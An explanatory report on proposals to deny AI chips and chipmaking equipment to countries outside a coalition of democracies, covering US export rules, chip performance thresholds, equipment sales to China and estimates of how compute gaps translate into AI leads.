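# Denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside a coalition

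## What the coalition strategy proposes and what would be denied

Governments use export controls on AI chips to forbid the sale of certain processors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in particular countries. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. Some strategies for managing the arrival of advanced AI would expand these controls. A coalition of allied states would share AI chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny both to non-members, above all China. Proponents expect denial to preserve the members' lead in AI, and expect that lead to let members bargain from strength and later draw other states into a common order.

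The fullest recent statement of the strategy is *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to keep both from adversaries. Members would also align their safety rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards. They would share AI's economic gains, produce cyberdefences and drones for their common defence, and coordinate economic policy if AI puts people out of work. Every member would have to renounce AI-powered repression at home.

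Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow steadily. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit less natural partners that accept its standards, and ideally include the whole world eventually. He argues that if some governments never join, democracies will still be in the best position to contain and outcompete them.

Amodei expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and imagines a nation assigning ten million of these virtual experts to military strategy, ten million to weapons research and so on. A country three years behind, he writes, could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Much of the case for the proposal depends on that comparison. Denial would be hard to justify if a three-year gap in AI turned out to matter about as much as a three-year gap in mobile networks.

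The essay is inconsistent about whom the coalition would exclude. In one place Amodei would deny the supply chain to every non-member, in another only to adversaries, and the difference is large for a country such as India. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, was more specific when it described a similar "strategy of control". Its coalition would include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies, but not India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the world's AI chips, has no defence treaty with the United States and would presumably have to join as one of the other advanced democracies. If the coalition refuses only adversaries, countries that are neither members nor adversaries have little reason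 to join, since they can buy anyway. Refusing all non-members would give these countries a strong reason to join, but also a grievance.

The idea predates the 2026 essay. In October 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, crediting the word "entente" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and equipment. They would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that backed the coalition. Amodei compared this offer to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more of the world signed up, the remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. The 2026 version puts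 less emphasis on superiority and more on standards and mutual defence, but the mechanism is much the same.

LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, published a related proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its democratic allies would use their lead in AI supply chains to build rules against extreme risks while spreading prosperity. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejected the entente as contrary to America's own security interests and reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". By June 2026 the idea had reached heads of government. At a closed-door lunch of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was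 in favour but nothing binding came of the proposal.

### From denial to an accepted order

Taken apart, the strategy is a chain of four claims, and each needs the one before it.

1. Denial slows a rival. With fewer chips, a country's developers can train fewer models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.
2. The delay becomes a lead. The members keep advancing while the rival waits, so the gap in what their AI can do grows or at least holds.
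3. The lead becomes bargaining power. A rival that is behind, and expects to stay behind, has a reason to pay for relief.
4. Bargaining power becomes an accepted order. States that first came to terms under pressure go on to live by common rules because the rules suit them.

Anthropic has defended most of this chain in public. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for US-Chinese competition, gives the reasoning for the first two claims. Researchers use chips to test new ideas as well as to train models, so a country short of chips finds fewer ways to use them efficiently. The company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened the controls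 and also stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones). Anthropic considers such a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and thinks talks with China about AI safety go best when the American advantage is large.

The condition about distillation matters because denial restricts hardware, while the lead that matters is in capabilities. Better algorithms or plain copying can narrow that lead even if the hardware gap stays the same. Turning a lead into bargaining power is a different kind of problem. Engineers can count chips and compare models, but a government that is two years behind could still refuse to make concessions, depending on its pride, its fears and its trust in the other side's promises.

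Proponents would not consider the strategy a failure if China refused to bargain. Amodei argues that a lead would put democracies in the stronger position even without an agreement. Evidence that denying China chips and equipment does not slow it down would therefore refute nearly all of the case, whereas China's refusal to bargain would refute only half.

*2028* also treats the next couple of years as decisive, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by then. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique from a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputes that assumption and points out that in January 2025 Amodei predicted such systems would arrive in 2026–2027. The objection matters because each year of delay gives China another year to replace what it cannot buy. But a delay of about a year is short compared with the time it takes to build an advanced chip industry. The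 strategy would be much weaker if the decisive period were fifteen years away.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed another use for the lead in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A country can slow down more comfortably when no rival is close behind. His plan would first place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally have democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify it. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) notes that Amodei also called in the essay for measures to slow China and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Denial would therefore give coalition members time to be careful, and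 it is also supposed to help bring China into negotiations. A Chinese commentator in the article calls this combination contradictory.

### Three aims that pull apart

People who defend the controls often give several purposes at once. According to the legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials presented the October 2022 rules as a way to cut off the chips that support China's military modernisation, surveillance and wider economy. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described export controls as more than a preventive tool and potentially "a new strategic asset" that can impose costs on adversaries and wear down their military capabilities (quoted in Steinfeld 2025). Such statements can cover at least three aims: keeping a lead, extracting concessions, and stopping dangerous AI from spreading.

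A government that wants to keep a lead in AI over a rival should deny it chips and chipmaking equipment for as long as the lead matters. Every chip the government lets through works against that goal, and it can judge success by the gap between its best models and the rival's.

If the same government wants concessions, it has to be willing to lift the denial. Otherwise, the rival has no reason to make any. The government would judge this policy by what the rival agreed to do, and it might reasonably sell a few chips to get that agreement.

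Stopping the spread of dangerous AI is a different goal from staying ahead of rivals, because the danger can come from anyone, including a friendly state or a private group. If today's best model can help someone build a biological weapon, a country twelve months behind will have such a model in a year, and its developers may publish it for all to download. A lead helps here only if coalition members use the time to build defences. A rival can also be a partner in this effort, as the Soviet Union was when it became a founding party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) during the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) takes that treaty as the model for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would begin by giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and recording it in a registry, neither of which requires denying chips to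 China.

People who voted for the same export controls might disagree a year later if Beijing offered to admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres in exchange for a yearly quota of advanced chips. Someone who cares mainly about the lead would probably refuse, unless the inspections were worth more than the months of lead lost. For someone who imposed the controls to win concessions, the offer is what they wanted. Someone worried about dangerous AI would first ask whether inspectors could detect a dangerous training run at all.

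Amodei's proposal includes all three aims, which probably helps it attract supporters. Having three aims also makes the strategy hard to evaluate, because a defender can respond to failure on one aim by pointing to success on another.

### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip performs thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known American example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese one. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre. Their compute is the computing power they have for training, running and researching AI.

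Chips differ in processing power, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the processing power of an H100 counts as two. The unit ignores memory and software, so two countries with the same total may get different amounts of work from their chips.

A processor sits idle while it waits for data, and the usual remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its makers stack thin memory chips, connect them vertically, and place the stack right beside the processor, so that data travels a short distance over many wires at once. A factory that can produce processors but has no HBM cannot make competitive AI chips. Anthropic counts China's inability to make HBM at scale among the country's main bottlenecks.

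Making the processor itself requires chipmaking equipment. One machine deposits a thin film on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, an etching machine cuts away the exposed parts, and inspection tools check for faults. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers.

Lithography sets the limit on how fine the circuit can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

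width ≈ k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers have pushed down to about 0.3. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the best kind use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller NA of 0.33, they reach about 13.

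Factories can use older DUV machines to print lines finer than 40 nanometres by splitting one pattern over several exposures, though this takes more time and more steps and produces more faulty chips. China has many DUV machines but no EUV machines from abroad, so the trade in DUV machines, spare parts and servicing matters a good deal in the argument over denial.

A ban on chips hurts developers within months, because they planned to use those chips this year, while a ban on equipment works more slowly, mainly by keeping the buyer from making substitutes for the chips it cannot import. A coalition that denied only chips would give China a reason to build its own chip industry while leaving it able to buy the equipment to do so.

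Denial is conceivable at all because so few firms supply these goods.

| Country | What its firms supply | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Design of AI chips; design software; deposition, etching and inspection machines; some HBM | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Synopsys, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Micron |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of most advanced AI chips | TSMC |
| South Korea | Most HBM; some advanced manufacture | SK Hynix, Samsung |
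| Japan | Coating, etching and cleaning machines; some DUV lithography; chemicals and silicon | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Shin-Etsu |
| Netherlands | All commercial EUV lithography; most advanced DUV lithography | ASML |

oiip's *The Great AI Game*, a paper from an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes several key layers of this supply chain as monopolies or duopolies, or close to it. EUV shows how they come about. To make the light, ASML's machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and since glass absorbs that light, it steers the beam with mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. The light source comes from ASML's subsidiary in California. A newcomer would have to match the whole network of suppliers, then persuade one of a handful of chipmakers to risk a factory on an untried machine. Decades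 of research spending stand in the way, and money alone does not shorten them much.

No country in the table controls the whole supply chain. The United States designs the chips but relies on Taiwan to make them, and Taiwan relies on Dutch machines and Korean memory, so American strategists seek the others as partners. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, lists South Korea's ability to control inputs to the AI supply chain among its strengths as an ally. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* makes a similar case for Japan.

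### The case for selling widely

Up to now the coalition exists mostly as a proposal, while the controls are mainly American policy with partial support from allies. They have moved in both directions:

- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: The Biden administration tightens the rules.
- January 2025: The Biden administration caps chip exports to most of the world; the Trump administration later rescinds the caps.
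- 2025: The Trump administration blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them.
- Early 2026: The administration opens the way for sales of the stronger H200.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issues a rule against remote access to advanced chips by Chinese AI firms.
- 3 December 2026: Three chip-export bills get final clearance to join the annual defence bill.

The last two steps tighten the controls again. In a statement titled *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomes the November rule as protection for the American lead. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bills would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The loosening in between was partly due to a rival theory that the United States gains more by selling chips widely and keeping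 the buyers dependent.

Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Huang lobbied President Trump in person to lift the block on the H20 and argued that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none. The dependence would come largely from software, because programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's tools, and moving their code to another maker's chips can take months. Each sale also helps to pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips and takes an order away from Huawei. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* warns that denial may instead guarantee Chinese chipmakers a captive market at home and so speed China's drive to supply itself.

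Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Anthropic has an interest in the opposite one because it competes with Chinese developers. A Tsinghua University scholar makes that charge against Anthropic in the People's Daily article. Both companies' arguments have to be judged on their merits.

Amodei answers that spreading American telecoms equipment may have made sense, but AI has far greater strategic consequences, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*, which summarises his remarks to Bloomberg. The argument has some merit, since a Chinese data centre's owner can use its chips for research no matter who designed them. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls did not create its wish for independence.

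If Chinese chipmakers are held back by a lack of customers, Huang is right that American sales would hurt them. But a captive market helps them less if they are short of chipmaking machines and memory, because they cannot fill the orders they already have.

The two camps disagree mostly about processors and are closer on equipment. Someone who wants China to depend on American chips also has strong reason to keep EUV machines away from it, because China would not need Nvidia if it could make equally good chips. Even with processors, the dependence Huang describes is most useful to American diplomacy as a threat to stop selling, and carrying out that threat, as Washington briefly did with the H20, encourages China to look for another supplier.

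## How export controls block chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and runs the licensing process. An exporter first establishes what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. If those facts call for an export licence, officials decide whether to grant one, and anybody who ships without it risks a penalty. When the Trump administration reversed itself on the H20 chip and then opened the way for the H200, it changed how officials decide on those licences but left most of American export law alone.

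### From the item to the penalty

The bureau keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so an exporter can't avoid the controls by building the chips into a server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for AI chips to many other countries that Washington associates with security or missile risks, partly because chips could pass through them to China. Officials presume approval for most of these countries, but refusal for any country in the group under an American arms embargo, which includes China. They also presume refusal if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the chips are for a data centre elsewhere. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*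 (2026) now generally requires a licence for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand too.

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. An exporter generally needs a licence to send them anything under American jurisdiction, even goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. Listed companies could get round this by buying through a firm with a different name, so in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any firm that a listed company owns by half or more. Two months later it suspended that change for one year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

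Suppliers can still sell to a company on the Entity List if officials grant a licence, so the effect of a listing depends on how officials decide applications. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the list since December 2020, but at first officials presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres or finer. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained the record of one equipment maker, which applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The bureau approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. Most of the approved goods were probably for older kinds of chips.

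The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened license review for AI chips. Officials now consider exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.

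The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can also impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. Foreign companies are often beyond the reach of American courts, so the government's more practical threat is to put them on the Entity List or cut off their American supplies.

These controls work only if someone detects violations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted users from reaching equivalent computing power over a network. The rules themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

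### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the bureau uses a score called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

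- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same in both formats. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest one counts.

The rules of October 2022 required a licence only for chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, scored 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had essentially the same processors as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. The H800 could therefore be sold to China without a licence, although its score was more than three times the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s,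 and its engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the limits, which come to this:

| Total processing performance | A licence is necessary if density is |
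|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | anything |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | never |

Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the licence requirement by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A quarter of an H100 would score 3,956, under 4,800, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But the quarter would need a licence anyway, because its density would still be about 19. The designer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips to get each one below 1,600, and linking that many small chips wastes much of their speed.

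The limits in the same table explain the H20's design. A chip that scores 2,400 must have an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to stay under a density of 1.6, but a lithography machine can print only about 858 in one piece. The practical ceiling for a chip made from a single piece of silicon is therefore just under 2,400, on at least 750 square millimetres. The H20 scores 2,368 on 814 square millimetres, the same area as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9. To comply with the rule, Nvidia uses as much silicon for each H20 as for an H100 but gets 15 per cent of the processing performance.

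Memory speed matters as well as processing performance. When a model generates text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often limits how fast it can work. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. In April 2025 the bureau stopped H20 sales by sending Nvidia a letter, which officials can use to require a licence for a product that the published limits do not cover. Under the rule of January 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it scores under 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200, which has the same score as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The new score limit, like the old one, therefore seems to be based on an existing product.

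Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, with the best chip Nvidia could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the processing performance if the exportable chip is the H20, and 3.54 times if it is the H200. They calculate the same 3.54 ratio for the original 2022 limits. They found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continues, the gap will grow elevenfold over five years under an unchanged limit, unless Chinese firms make better chips than those Nvidia can export.

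### Rules for factories in other countries

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so the chip could reach China without passing through the United States. The bureau controls such chips mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to some products made abroad. The rule applies only if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. Practically every advanced chip meets this condition, because practically every advanced chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The product must also match a description, such as a chip above the limits, and be headed for a covered destination or company.

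TSMC obeys because it could not run its factories for long without American suppliers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau kept this control's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote its rules in November 2026.

In December 2024 the United States began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately to China, including HBM from South Korea, the main supplier. The limit is based on the memory's speed divided by the area of its package, and is set at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack reaches about 7. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that exporters can generally still sell memory built to the eight-year-old HBM2 standard, but not HBM2e or anything newer.

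The rule does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because whether it can be exported then depends on the processor's score. A Chinese company could therefore get modern HBM inside an H20, while Huawei could not buy the same stacks for its Ascend chips. That makes sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese chip users.

### Equipment, parts and repairs

The equipment controls have two layers. One applies to all of China and covers more than three dozen types of machine used only to make advanced chips, meaning processors at 16/14 nanometres or finer and the denser kinds of memory. The other applies to particular buyers, such as companies on the Entity List and factories that already produce advanced chips, and covers nearly all the chipmaking equipment American firms make.

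A large class of machines that can make both old and new chips falls between the layers of control. An etching machine, for example, can process wafers for washing machine chips or for AI data centre chips. Any Chinese factory outside the restricted group can buy such machines without a licence, and may then use them to make finer chips than it declared or pass them on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has applied the foreign direct product rule to equipment from countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but it exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. After long diplomacy, those two instead adopted their own China-wide controls, similar to the American ones. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. The bureau's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) also brought several American controls into line with those of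 partner countries.

Export controls on lithography machines are strictest for the most advanced models. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In late 2023 it also restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion DUV models, which print through a film of water and can produce 5-nanometre chips with enough repeated exposures. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needed a licence only for certain advanced factories. In 2024, Chinese orders for the restricted 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled. The 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, though with more steps and more waste.

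Chipmaking machines also need parts, software updates and engineers. American citizens and companies need a US licence to support restricted factories that make advanced chips, even to repair machines already installed there. No ally restricts support as broadly. ASML, which has a repair centre in Beijing, applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two Huawei-linked factories, but none of the applications that the House Select Committee saw had been approved. ASML can still ship most parts from the Netherlands without an American licence.

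### What the five big toolmakers still sold

The Select Committee's figures come from a study it published in October 2025, after collecting sales data for eleven months from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. These five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. In 2024 Chinese customers paid them $38 billion, which was 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. Most of the $38 billion came from state-owned companies. China bought 70 per cent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

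The committee also counted sales to companies already on an American restricted list at the time of sale. The three American firms' sales to such companies fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The two firms' combined sales to such companies had more than tripled since 2022. The committee does not allege any crime. Dutch and Japanese law mostly allowed these sales, and some of the American lists restrict investment rather than exports.

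Restricting sales to named companies left gaps even in the controls on American sellers. Lam Research's sales to restricted companies fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, but its sales to the wider group of companies that had been listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new firms replaced the restricted ones and bought freely until the US listed them too. It wants the US to list more companies and every coalition member to stop selling equipment to those listed. It also wants China-wide bans on all machines for large wafers, including older immersion DUV machines, and restrictions on components.

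Much of the $38 billion paid for machines that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Some of it was probably stockpiling ahead of new rules, since China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in early 2025. The committee itself found that China's capacity for advanced processors had grown only a little since SMIC's listing in 2020 and the controls of 2022. The controls therefore seem to have worked fairly well on the machines they fully covered, but they left out many useful machines.

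### Which to refuse first

A ban on chips hurts within months, while a ban on chipmaking machines takes years to show its effect because it keeps future factories from opening. A ban on memory takes effect somewhere between the two, because buyers can use their stockpiles first. The committee quotes a 2025 estimate that Huawei would make 800,000 of its best AI chips that year with the help of stockpiled HBM, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if China's own HBM production remained a bottleneck. A ban on parts and repairs works faster than a ban on new machines because it affects existing production.

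The risk of stockpiling is also why the bureau gave so little notice in 2022. It explained a year later that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and hoard components.

Some invented numbers make the difference in timing easier to see. Take a country that imports 900,000 AI chips a year and makes 100,000. Assume that its own output doubles every year as long as it can buy foreign machines, and otherwise stays flat. Its yearly supply, in thousands of chips, would then be:

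| Year | Chips refused, equipment sold | Chips sold, equipment refused | Both refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 100 |

A country that can buy chipmaking machines but no chips is far worse off for four years than one that can buy chips but no machines. In the fifth year it has more chips, and foreign countries can't cut off its supply by refusing to sell it chips. The other country still depends on foreigners for 90 per cent of its supply. Assuming that the first country's output doubles every year is optimistic, and the second would make some progress with its own machines, but slower growth would only delay the year in which the first overtakes the second.

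Whether a coalition should worry more about selling chips or selling chipmaking equipment depends on when it expects AI to matter most. If the next two years are decisive, as Anthropic believes, nearly everything depends on chips, because equipment controls can do little in that time. Over ten years, equipment controls matter far more than chip controls. A coalition that is unsure of the timing has a reason to block both. One that wants to keep China dependent on its chips would sell them but withhold the equipment.

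From 2022 to 2024 the United States and its allies came close to the policy in the first column. They refused China the best chips but sold it tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, the combination that most helps a buyer become independent. The Select Committee warns that once China can make advanced chips and the machines for them at scale, the threat to cut off either will be worthless. The United States moved towards selling chips when it decided to allow H200 sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defended this by saying the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But any lasting dependence relies on the equipment controls, and the January 2026 rule did nothing to close the gaps in them.

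## How much of a lead in AI the denial of computing power gives

A country that cannot buy AI chips or the machines to make them still has some compute from old stock, chips made in its own factories and data centres rented abroad. It has less than it would like, and the shortage affects more than one part of its developers' work.

Models generally get better when developers train them with more compute, so a developer with fewer chips either trains a weaker model or waits longer for an equally good one. Developers also use compute to work out how to train. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes companies putting a lot of compute into experiments that compare training recipes. Researchers without free chips have to wait to test their ideas.

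Chips also limit how much work a finished model can do. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would run on chips, so a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of the geniuses. It would earn less, because serving each customer takes chips, and do less research, because AI now does part of the work of AI researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's compute, with 64 per cent going to research on stronger models and 19 per cent to serving customers. A company with a tenth as many chips could not serve the same customers even if it stopped all its research.

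### Turning a compute gap into years

A rival can reach the leader's present position by adding chips or using better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that needs less compute to reach the same capability. Analysts therefore multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". A developer that adopts a method needing half the compute doubles its effective compute without adding chips.

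Suppose the rival has G times less compute than the leader, and its effective compute grows g-fold each year. After t years it has multiplied its effective compute by gᵗ, and it reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ equals G. So the lag in years is

t = ln G / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a rival gets no new chips but keeps up with algorithmic progress, its effective compute grows by that factor each year (g = 6). If its physical compute also triples every year, g = 18.

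| Compute gap (G) | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 25 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

The lead grows only with the logarithm of the gap in compute, so even large cuts to a rival's chips add only months. Halving a rival's compute adds a little under five months if g is 6 and about three if g is 18. Widening the gap from tenfold to 25-fold requires taking away 60 per cent of the rival's remaining chips and adds only four to six months.

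The leader keeps advancing while the rival tries to catch up. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag stays constant. It lengthens only if the compute gap widens. For example, if the leader's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year while the rival's doubles, and both get the same algorithms, the lag grows by about one month a year.

Ho's sixfold figure is on the high side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of around three- or fourfold a year, including Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold. With g = 3 and no new chips, a tenfold gap in computing power gives a lead of 2.1 years.

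The formula also assumes that the rival has the leader's algorithms, but American companies keep many of theirs secret. If the secrets triple the leader's efficiency, the rival has to close a 30-fold gap instead of a 10-fold one, which at g = 6 takes 1.9 years instead of 1.3. Guarding those secrets, which chip controls don't do, would then add as much to the lead as taking away two thirds of the rival's chips.

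A rival short of compute also discovers less by itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A rival with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times more slowly. If the leader improved its algorithms sixfold in a year, the rival, working in complete isolation, would improve its own about 1.9-fold. At that rate, without new chips, it would need 3.6 years to make up a tenfold gap in compute through better algorithms. Chinese laboratories are far from isolated, since they read the same papers as everyone else, but they become more isolated as American companies publish less.

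Some algorithms also give their full benefit only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training compute and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A rival whose compute stays small gains less from the same published idea, so the growth in efficiency measured on the leader's models probably overstates the rival's.

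### The gap in late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which makes G about 7. They also report that the capacity added worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's stock grows at that pace and algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, g is between 7.5 and 15, and the lag is between nine months and a year. This estimate is rough, because the number of chips the best laboratory has cannot be worked out from a national total, and Chinese firms also use compute in other countries.

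The main measure of the actual gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

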